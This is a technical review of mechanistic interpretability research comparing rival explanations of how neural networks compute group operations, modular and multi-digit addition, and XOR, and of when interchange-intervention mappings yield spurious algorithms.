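Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five cards and 100 on permutations of six. In over 99.2% of the neurons, sorting the permutations by coset reduced the variation in the neuron's input, usually to almost nothing. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Matrices alone don't predict this pattern. Stander and colleagues also argued that the coset and matrix accounts can't be equivalent, because the permutations of five cards have 156 subgroups (which define the cosets) but only seven basic kinds of matrix.

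They then changed the networks in ways that should reveal whether cosets matter. Wu and colleagues repeated the changes on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no useful cosets to work with, only approximate ones of the kind that McCracken and colleagues describe. Average accuracy was nevertheless much the same:

| Change to the network | Permutations of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
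|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues thought it especially telling that the absolute value intervention also lowered the loss, but it lowered the loss in the modulo 53 networks too. These interventions provide little support for the coset account, because networks that don't use cosets pass the same tests, though different results could have counted against it.

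Wu and colleagues related two earlier findings about individual neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the weights a neuron applies to each input follow a single kind of matrix, and Stander and colleagues had found that these weights are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. For example, the trace follows a single kind of matrix, but it can't be constant on cosets when it has its largest value at only one permutation. Weights have both properties exactly when they have the form that Wu and colleagues describe, a set of points measured along a direction.

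Their account also explains a difference that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Two of the basic kinds of matrix for five cards are both four by four, yet networks learn one far more often than the other. The smallest set of points contains 5 for the common kind and 10 for the rare kind. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare kind, and these networks had only 128.

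### Proofs as a test between accounts

Wu and colleagues tested each account by trying to turn it into a proof that a network is accurate. Like Yip and colleagues' guarantee for the doubling step, the proof is meant to take less work than running the network on every input, here all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

Their program takes a trained network's weights and a proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score leads for each input pair in the idealised network, then calculates a limit on how much the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 7, the trained network must also be right. The share of pairs that pass this check is a guaranteed minimum for the trained network's accuracy. The guarantee holds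 even if the explanation is wrong, because the check accounts for how far the trained network can depart from it.

A false explanation tends to fail because the idealised network it produces is far from the real one, so the possible differences between them exceed the lead. An idle explanation, which is true but omits too much, fails because the program must either assume the worst about the missing details or check them case by case, which takes about as long as trying every input. The matrix account has this weakness because it doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply.

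Wu and colleagues' own explanation is specific enough to save work. In the idealised network, the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair of shuffles, so a single run is enough to find the lead. For 100 networks trained on five cards, the results were:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
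| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but for most networks it was near either 100% or 0%. Wu and colleagues found that their account didn't hold for 45 of the 100 networks. Some of these used different directions for different neurons, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the remaining 55. The account failed more often on some other tasks, including for 48% of networks trained on four cards and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five cards.

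This is a stronger test than checking whether an idealised network solves the task, because a proof also has to limit the distance between the idealised network and the trained one. Swaroop's rebuilt networks for modular addition, for example, did well even when the original networks did badly. But a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an account. The coset account scored zero on every network even though nearly all neurons respect cosets, and Wu and colleagues admit that the way they turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The test also can't distinguish between two accounts that lead to the same idealised network, so it can't settle whether accounts are nested or the same under recoding.

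In the 55 networks that fit Wu and colleagues' account, both earlier findings nest under it. Each follows from the more detailed account by leaving something out, and neither follows from the other. This is what the more modest version of the one-algorithm view predicts, since the two correct accounts both follow from a third that a person can understand. The literal claim that the network computes ρ(x)ρ(y) and nothing else is only approximately true, because of K. The other 45 networks also show both earlier patterns, but we can't tell whether the findings nest under one account there until someone explains how those networks' neurons work together.

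### A helix in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, along with everything else they learn. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models store a number as a kind of helix. One part of the state grows steadily with the number, like height along a spring, while other parts go around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. So 36 and 46 sit at the same point on the first three circles but at different points on the last, and at different heights.

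Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with a different first number, such as 12 + 59 instead of 36 + 59, and replacing its state at that number with one for 36. Copying in the real state raised the score of the original answer, 95, by 8.34 in the best layer. A state rebuilt from only the helix's nine components raised it by 7.21. States rebuilt from general-purpose summaries of similar size raised it by 6.13 (the state's main directions of variation) and 3.09 (a polynomial). Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the entire state. The helix therefore seems to hold most of the information about a number that the model needs for addition.

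The state at the end of the prompt also resembled a helix, in this case for the sum. In GPT-J, attention mostly in layers 9 to 14 moves the two numbers' helices to this position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they point out that networks can produce the same result in other ways, as the pizza algorithm does. Their evidence therefore supports using "clock" as a name for what the model computes, but doesn't show that the model follows the clock algorithm's steps.

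GPT-J needed only about 1% of its neurons to complete 80% of the sums. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves and lines preserved roughly 75% of the performance they gave with their real inputs. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think probably uses modified algorithms.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic by using many simple rules at once, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the Llama3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

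In the smaller Llama model, a set of attention heads and layers accounted for 96% of performance. Within its middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to do the arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 along with those of nearby numbers, while neurons that respond to other patterns also raise the score of 158. The correct answer gets the highest score because these small increases add up.

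Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. Switching off neurons for several rules that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply. These are good tests of whether the neurons matter for the prompts they respond to, but weaker evidence that the rules describe the neurons fully, because removing a neuron also removes anything else it does. The researchers also chose the list of rules by looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers.

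Whether the rules described by Nikankin and colleagues conflict with the helix account depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. They contrast these rules with a robust procedure that always works, but GPT-J gets about a fifth of its sums wrong, so its method does not always work under either account.

The two accounts could also describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron reads the circle with period 10 and responds most strongly at 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit its activation with a wave that peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on. If the neuron is active only near the peaks, Nikankin and colleagues would record the rule "the answer ends in 5". A neuron that reads the parts of the helix with longer periods could also match a rule about a range. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as a partial view and mention heuristics that rely on waves.

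### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. According to the news story *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, one path adds approximate values and gets "92ish". Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

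The two paths are incomparable, since knowing a number's last digit doesn't give its rough size, or vice versa. The six-state counter illustrates another difference between them. The last digits of two numbers always determine the last digit of their sum, so "adds modulo 10" is an exact description. The rough sizes of two numbers don't always determine the rough size of their sum. For example, 31 + 31 is 62 and 39 + 39 is 78, although both sums add two numbers in the thirties. But neither path produces the answer alone, so they are best seen as two parts of one algorithm.

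This picture fits the helix well. The circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 encode the last digit, and the line and the largest circle encode the rough size. GPT-J's mistakes also fit it. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% too high by exactly 10, as if GPT-J had got the last digit right and the rough size wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a failure to carry, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They think the errors come from how the later layers read the helix.

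| Account | Models | What it mainly describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix and clock | GPT-J (in most detail), Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | How the model stores the numbers and their sum | How it combines the two helices, and about a quarter of the key neurons' performance |
| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B (in most detail), Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Which prompts activate a neuron and which answers it favours | 9% of the key neurons, and how neurons detect their patterns |
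| Two paths | Claude | How rough size and last digit combine | How often the model adds this way |

Later work has tried to connect some of these findings. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an algorithmic and a heuristic camp, and offers a layer-by-layer account of Llama-3-8B to link them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* argues that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts. Goodfire illustrates this with months, and describes a model that adds on several circles in parallel. To add 6 and 8, the model adds their remainders, 1 and 3, on the modulo-5 circle to get 4. On the modulo-10 circle, it adds 6 and 8 to get 4, and together the circles represent 14.

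It isn't yet clear that the sums modulo 2 and modulo 5 are two correct, incomparable accounts, the kind of pair that was missing from networks trained on modular addition. Goodfire's causal evidence comes from steering all the circles at once, so it doesn't show that each account holds when only its own circle changes. The circle for remainders modulo 10 may also interfere, as a third circle can in those networks.

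We cannot yet tell whether the helix and heuristics accounts nest. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J, while the other group concentrated on Llama3-8B, whose neurons include patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't find in GPT-J. The accounts probably nest in GPT-J, with the heuristics describing in more detail how neurons read the helix. One could check this by replacing the helix for the sum in GPT-J with the helix for another sum and recording the heuristic neurons in later layers. If they all respond as they would to the new sum, they read the helix and the accounts nest. If some still respond to the original numbers, the model has another way of adding that the helix account leaves out.

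## How many algorithms pass the standard tests in very small networks

Nobody can list every possible explanation of how GPT-J adds, so researchers compare the few they have thought of. For a network with six hidden neurons, a computer can test every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and found that tens of thousands of explanations can pass the usual tests for a single network. Most of the explanations they print in full describe one algorithm in different neurons or under different labels, but some describe different algorithms.

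### Two ways to search

One strategy is to find a circuit, as researchers usually call a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the same outputs as the whole network, and then work out what each of its neurons computes. The other is to start from a proposed algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables, using interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used the second strategy to study the same-or-different network.

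Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as a sub-network together with a mapping. Two explanations from the same strategy conflict if they differ in either part, so the same formula in two places counts as two conflicting explanations, even if they always predict the same outputs.

### Two formulas for "exactly one"

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. They then tried both strategies on the network.

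The first strategy yielded 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly. Interpreting a sub-network meant treating each neuron as a logic gate. This involved choosing a boundary, counting values above it as 1 and values below it as 0, and checking whether some gate produced those values from the neuron's inputs. The sub-networks had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

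With the second strategy, they tested only two algorithms:

$$(A\lor B)\land\lnot(A\land B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\lnot A\land B)\lor(A\land\lnot B).$$

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks whether only B is 1 or only A is 1. The researchers found 159 minimal mappings with a perfect IIA across the two algorithms, where "minimal" means that the mapping uses no unnecessary neurons.

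| A, B | At least one | Not both | Only B | Only A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These algorithms are incomparable because the first algorithm's variables separate (0, 0) from (1, 1) but not (0, 1) from (1, 0), and the second algorithm's variables do the reverse. Recoding the intermediate variables alone cannot turn one algorithm into the other, because recoding keeps every distinction.

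Both algorithms can still be true of one network. Suppose the first hidden layer holds "at least one", "not both" and a copy of A. The second layer combines all three into "only A" and "only B", and the output is 1 if either of those is 1. Changing a variable in the first layer has exactly the effect the first algorithm predicts, and changing one in the second layer has the effect the second algorithm predicts. This network fits within two layers of three neurons, but it is a hand-made example, and the trained network may work differently. Both algorithms also follow from a short, full description of the network, so the example doesn't refute the more modest version of the one-algorithm view.

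### Sorting 24 interpretations

In another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues found 59 sub-networks with a total of 114,230 interpretations. They print all 24 interpretations of one sub-network, which has two neurons in each hidden layer, so we can check how much those interpretations differ.

Both neurons in the network's first layer have a high value when neither input is 1, a middle value when one input is 1, and a low value when both are. Such a neuron computes "not both" if the boundary between 0 and 1 is set below the middle value, and "neither" if it is set above. Shagrir's three-level voltage gate is ambiguous in the same way. In each of the 24 interpretations, one neuron computes "not both" and the other computes "neither". The interpretations form 12 pairs, and the two in each pair differ only in which neuron computes which function.

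The remaining 12 interpretations fall into three groups of four. Interpretations in the same group agree on each neuron's value for every input and differ only in which gates they assign to the neurons. For example, one interpretation says that a second-layer neuron computes "not both, or neither", while another says that it copies "not both". These gates give different results only if "neither" is true and "not both" is false. No input can produce that combination, but an interchange intervention can, by replacing the value of one first-layer neuron and leaving the other unchanged. The two interpretations therefore make different predictions about such interventions, but the consistency check never tested those predictions.

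The three groups differ in where they put the boundaries in the second layer. On ordinary inputs, all 24 interpretations follow from one account, in which the first layer registers how many inputs are 1 and the later layers check whether that number is one.

### Four formulas that passed

The researchers also ran the second strategy on this network. Of 56 possible formulas for XOR, four passed, with 12 minimal mappings in all:

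| Formula | In words | Mappings |
|---|---|---|
| ¬(A∧B) ∧ (A∨B) | Not both, and at least one | 2 |
| ¬((A∧B) ∨ ¬(A∨B)) | Not (both or neither) | 2 |
| ¬((A∧B) ∨ ¬(A∨B)) ∧ (A∨B) | Not (both or neither), and at least one | 4 |
| ¬(((A∧B) ∨ ¬(A∨B)) ∨ ¬(A∨B)) | Not ((both or neither) or neither) | 4 |

The first two formulas use the same neurons and are the same under recoding, since "neither" is just "at least one" with 0 and 1 swapped. If the permitted mappings include such swaps, the two formulas are also equivalent by Sun and Toneva's criterion, because every network that implements one then implements the other. The last two formulas are related in the same way. That leaves two algorithms, one of which checks a second time that at least one input is 1.

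One mapping for the first formula contradicts one for the third. Both assign "at least one" to the third neuron of the first layer, but the mapping for the third formula assigns "neither" to a different neuron. If the input is (0, 0) and the third neuron is set to the value it has on (0, 1), the first formula predicts that the output changes to 1, while the third predicts that it stays 0 because the "neither" neuron hasn't changed. The network can't do both, so by the paper's definition the two mappings can't both have a perfect IIA. Either the published list contains a mistake or the search used a weaker test than the definition. In both cases one of the explanations is false, and this pair is not evidence that the network has two algorithms.

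### What changes the count

In the basic set-up, networks had an average of 2.70 algorithms, with 2.84 minimal mappings for each. Much of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from the same algorithm mapping onto different parts of a network. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one minimal mapping. The share with exactly one algorithm must be higher, since one algorithm can have several mappings in the same network.

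The number of explanations grew as the hidden layers got wider and fell when a network learned several gates at once, up to four, but there was still more than one. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of sub-networks, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. It made no significant difference to the second strategy. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so training isn't needed to produce them.

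Méloux and colleagues also examined part of a larger network that classifies digits and found 3,209 sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour. Counting interpretations as well would presumably have given a much larger number.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at ICLR in 2026, looks for the conditions that make sub-networks unique. It reports that wider layers lead to significantly more equivalent sub-networks. Task complexity strongly predicted uniqueness, while training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with it. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with increasingly many redundant versions, so a network can have many equivalent sub-networks but only one route from input to output.

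### Stricter tests for sub-networks

A natural response is to keep only the smallest sub-network, which requires choosing among several meanings of "smallest". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four of them using a toy network of XOR gates. For example, if two components always cancel each other out, removing both would not change the output, but removing only one can. A search that removes one component at a time therefore keeps both.

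In a larger network, sometimes only one candidate passes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports an exact search for sets of attention heads that carry the answer to sentences like the one about John and Mary, in language models the size of GPT-2 small. In each of the five models that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough to carry it.

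*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a tiny XOR network, tries four scores that treat a sub-network as one component and everything else as its environment. Sufficiency measures whether the component restores the right answer when the environment comes from a different run, and necessity measures whether the answer disappears when the component is removed. Several sub-networks had perfect scores on both. A sub-network is complete if the environment can't produce the answer without it, and independent if it doesn't need the environment. One choice of neurons, number 34, had the highest score on both completeness and independence.

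But number 34 comes in several versions with the same neurons and different connections, and these all tied. Some of these versions do not nest, because each has a connection the other lacks. The result also covers only one network, and it identifies where the computation happens, not which algorithm is implemented there. A researcher would still have to choose among interpretations of number 34, since all 24 interpretations described earlier belong to a single sub-network.

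### Many sub-networks in language models

Researchers disagree about what multiple sub-networks mean in larger models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sub-networks that complete the John and Mary sentences, and penalised each new one for overlapping with those already found. Two of the sub-networks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were each 100% accurate when the researchers set all other connections to zero. They shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many distinct mechanisms.

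A control in the same paper complicates this. Removing the first sub-network and keeping everything else lowered accuracy to 46.2%, about what guessing gives, even though 93% of the second sub-network's connections were still in place. The second sub-network can do the task alone, but it doesn't do it when the first is removed from the full model, either because it needs the connections they share or because the rest of the model interferes. A sub-network's ability to do a task in isolation is therefore weak evidence that it does the task in the intact model.

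*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 75 sub-networks in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers varied how common the words were and ran each search for a sub-network three times on fresh samples. In the largest model, sub-networks from the same frequency range shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and those from different ranges shared 36.6%. Repeating the search on fresh samples changed the sub-network almost as much as changing the frequency range did.

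The connections that seemed specific to one range of words were not, since only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches and they helped with other words 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the sub-networks' performance. Internal states from different ranges were also interchangeable in those models, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.94. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same methods detected a difference.

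This is good evidence that finding different sub-networks doesn't establish different algorithms. The model may still have more than one algorithm, because the researchers didn't compare rival interpretations of the connections that the sub-networks share.

Separate groups of neurons in a language model can have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models two-step questions, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Yavuz then gave 12 selected neurons the values they have when the question asks for the main character instead, which often changed the answer to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

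However, the neurons' effects roughly added up, so it seems that separate subsets could each have enough combined effect to determine the output without being separate algorithms. Such subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

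### From six neurons to billions

A complete search of a network with six hidden neurons finds more than one explanation that passes the standard tests. Even a network this small is enough to show that passing the tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues think uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control a network, but that it does if the explanation is meant to provide understanding.

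The counts don't carry over to large models, which differ in two ways that have opposite effects on how many algorithms pass. XOR has four possible inputs, so an algorithm can fail on only 16 combinations of base and source. A realistic task has vastly more, and many interpretations that agree on four inputs would disagree on a larger set. But a larger network also has more neurons that could implement an algorithm, and the number of explanations grew with width even in the tiny networks. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in a language model, where researchers can't list all the candidate algorithms, let alone all the ways of matching them to neurons.

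## Whether restrictions on the mapping leave one algorithm

In the tiny XOR networks, the variables of the algorithms that passed corresponded to plain groups of neurons. In larger networks, researchers usually recode a layer first, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did when they rotated the first layer of the same-or-different network. Recoding gives rival algorithms more ways to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if researchers permit every reversible recoding, any network that meets some mild conditions implements any algorithm for its task. So when a network appears to implement several algorithms, loose mappings must be the reason in at least some cases.

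### Any network, any algorithm

The theorem has five conditions:

1. One can list the possible inputs, as with strings of text or images of a fixed size.
2. Different inputs never put a layer in the same state.
3. Each layer has, for every possible output, some state that leads to it.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
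5. The network solves the task.

Every layer then has a reversible recoding under which all interchange interventions turn out as the algorithm predicts.

The proof constructs this recoding layer by layer. For example, suppose a network for the same-or-different task keeps its 16 inputs distinct. We can number the inputs by reading them as binary, so that (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (0, 1, 0, 0) is 4. We can then recode a layer so that two of its coordinates each hold the input's number. A run on input 13 gives (13, 13), and a run on input 4 gives (4, 4). We can match the first coordinate with the variable of any algorithm, such as the one that stores the first object, because the input's number determines the variable's value. For input 4, the first object is 0.

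Next, we copy the first coordinate from the run on input 4 into the run on input 13. The result is (4, 13), which no ordinary run produces, so we can still choose which network state it stands for. The algorithm combines the first object of input 4 with the rest of input 13, which makes (0, 1, 0, 1), and predicts a yes. So we let (4, 13) stand for an unused network state that leads to a yes. We do the same for the other 239 mixed pairs. Every swap now has the predicted effect, even if the network never uses the identity of the first object.

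The full proof replaces the input numbers with real numbers. There are always enough unused states, because the runs use only countably many and a layer has uncountably many. The spare coordinate carries the values of earlier variables to the next layer.

The hand-built same-or-different network violates the second condition. The inputs (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) put its first hidden layer in the same state. If the first object is set to 0, the first-object algorithm predicts yes for one of these inputs and no for the other. The network can't give both answers from one state, so it doesn't implement that algorithm under any recoding of the layer. Discarding information therefore rules out some algorithms under any mapping.

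Trained networks seldom discard information so completely. Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their trained same-or-different network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same state. They also prove that a transformer with random initial weights gives different inputs different states with probability 1.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam used a similar trick in 1988 to argue that an ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A machine might alternate between states A and B for four seconds. Over the same four seconds, the rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. Under other definitions, it would run any other four-step program.

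The grouping covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if it had started in state B. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that David Chalmers answered such arguments by requiring that a system divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the program's parts.

The theorem shows that this answer also needs a limit on what counts as a part. In both arguments, the states never repeat, so they serve as labels, and the interpreter does the computing. But the recoding achieves more than Putnam's grouping because it also gives the right counterfactual result for every interchange intervention.

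### Fitting the maps

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee anyone can find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues searched for three kinds of map: single neurons, linear maps (in effect rotations), and reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated functions and be run backwards. For the same-or-different task, their main reversible map had ten layers, while the network it was meant to explain had three.

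IIA for the two-equalities algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with the reversible map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights, on inputs that weren't used to fit them. Since the untrained network can't do the task, the map must have learned to compare the objects itself.

The first-object algorithm stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The researchers think their reversible map was too small to fit the very complicated function that the theorem describes. The map reached an IIA above 0.99 on the examples used to fit it when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 0.55 when there were 1,280,000.

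The trained network also makes this map hard to learn. Among the sampled inputs that agreed on both equalities, the closest two were about 0.085 apart before the first layer and 0.0003 apart in the third. The closest two that disagreed on an equality were 0.015 apart in that layer. So the trained network nearly erases the details that the first-object algorithm needs, and the hand-built network erases them entirely. How hard a map is to learn can therefore be evidence about the network, even when the theorem guarantees that the map exists.

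The researchers also tested four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm had a single variable for whether the names reappear in their original order. Only the two larger models learn this task, but reversible maps gave a perfect IIA for all four models before they were trained. A map can score higher than the model because a swap between two different inputs produces a state that depends on the choice of map, whatever the model would have answered.

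Simpler maps began to work as training went on. The largest model started to learn the task at around step 3,000:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Reversible, eight layers | Nearly perfect from the start |
| Reversible, four layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, rising roughly with the model's accuracy |

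Sutter, Minder and colleagues have the intuition that after training the computation happens in the model rather than in the map, and that linear maps are the ones to trust, but they say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps, too, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

### When the right algorithm is known

The best evidence for linear maps is an experiment in an appendix to the same paper. The task involves three comparisons, P, Q and R, and the answer is yes if P and Q both hold or if Q and R both hold. One algorithm first computes "P and Q" and "Q and R". The other first computes "Q" and "P or R".

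These algorithms are incomparable because only the first separates the case where just P and Q hold from the case where just Q and R hold, and only the second separates the case where just Q holds from the case where none holds.

The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's. Both were over 99.9% accurate. They then tested both algorithms on each network:

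| Variables the network learned to store | Algorithm tested | IIA with single neurons or linear maps | IIA with reversible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | The same | About 1 | About 1 |
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Q, "P or R" | About 0.75 | About 1 |
| Q, "P or R" | The same | About 1 | About 1 |
| Q, "P or R" | "P and Q", "Q and R" | About 0.65 | About 1 |

With reversible maps, each network seems to have two correct algorithms that do not nest. The usual restriction to linear maps leaves only the algorithm the network learned, so the extra algorithm here is an artefact of the mapping.

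### Dormant directions

Linear maps can still mislead. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that combines a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant direction that could change the output but never varies in ordinary runs. *Parasite Features* summarises the illusion and a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues.

For example, suppose a network receives x, which is 1 or −1, and stores the three numbers (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always returns x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0, so the output always equals the third.

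If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = −1, swapping only the component along the diagonal between the first two numbers changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, just as we'd expect if the diagonal held x. But the third number, which normally carries x to the output, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues call such interventions unfaithful because they use directions that have no effect on the rest of the network. Wu and colleagues reply that a genuine variable can lie partly along such a direction. If a layer stores (x, x) and the next layer reads only the second number, swapping along the diagonal exactly reproduces the source run's state, so the intervention is valid.

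The reply seems right about ignored directions, but it doesn't work for the first example. The swap in that example makes a number nonzero that is always 0 in ordinary runs, and bypasses the number the network normally uses. Both the false location and the true one still support an algorithm with a variable for x, so this kind of illusion puts a variable in the wrong place but doesn't by itself give the network a second algorithm.

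### Parasite features

A related illusion can support a false algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues start with a language model that matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

Suppose another coordinate controls the verb, with plural above 0 and singular below. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so with the gender neuron listed first, their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If we take "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source and swap along the diagonal, the base's state becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb turns plural. The subject's gender then appears to control the verb's number, although nothing reads the gender neuron.

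The researchers call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output, where the two are causally unrelated in the network. The mapping then links them. A swap of one coordinate under a linear map has the form

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\langle r,\;h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}\rangle\,w,$$

where the map reads the difference between the runs along r and writes it along w. Under a rotation, r and w are the same direction, so the map has to compromise, as the diagonal does. Other linear maps can read along one direction and write mostly along another, and can amplify the change on the way.

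Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the separating direction and each group is compact enough. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. The proofs also assume that the network's ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's. The gender algorithm fails this requirement because it predicts "the woman are" and a competent model doesn't, so checking ordinary outputs would refute it before any intervention.

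The researchers nevertheless found maps in real models that let gender influence the verb form. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best such map made the intended verb form about 17 times as probable relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, rotations alone did as well as the looser maps, at about 12 times, so allowing only rotations doesn't reliably prevent this effect.

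### A carry that the model may not use

The addition experiment is more worrying, because the algorithm gives the right answers and researchers had seriously proposed it. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a variable for whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If we copy the carry variable's value from the second sum into the first, the first answer should fall to 81.

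Llama3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Earlier attempts to find the carry variable with rotations failed, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues used slightly looser maps and found a carry variable that seemed to work, most clearly in layer 20. They then tried to make the same carry information change the answer by amounts other than 10, and for every amount from 1 to 9 they found a map that worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible algorithm for addition uses the carry to change an answer by 7, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry to change the answer by 10.

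Removing the two dimensions the map found lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Llama therefore seems to depend very little on the two dimensions from the map, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama might still have a carry variable, stored elsewhere or in a form that linear maps miss.

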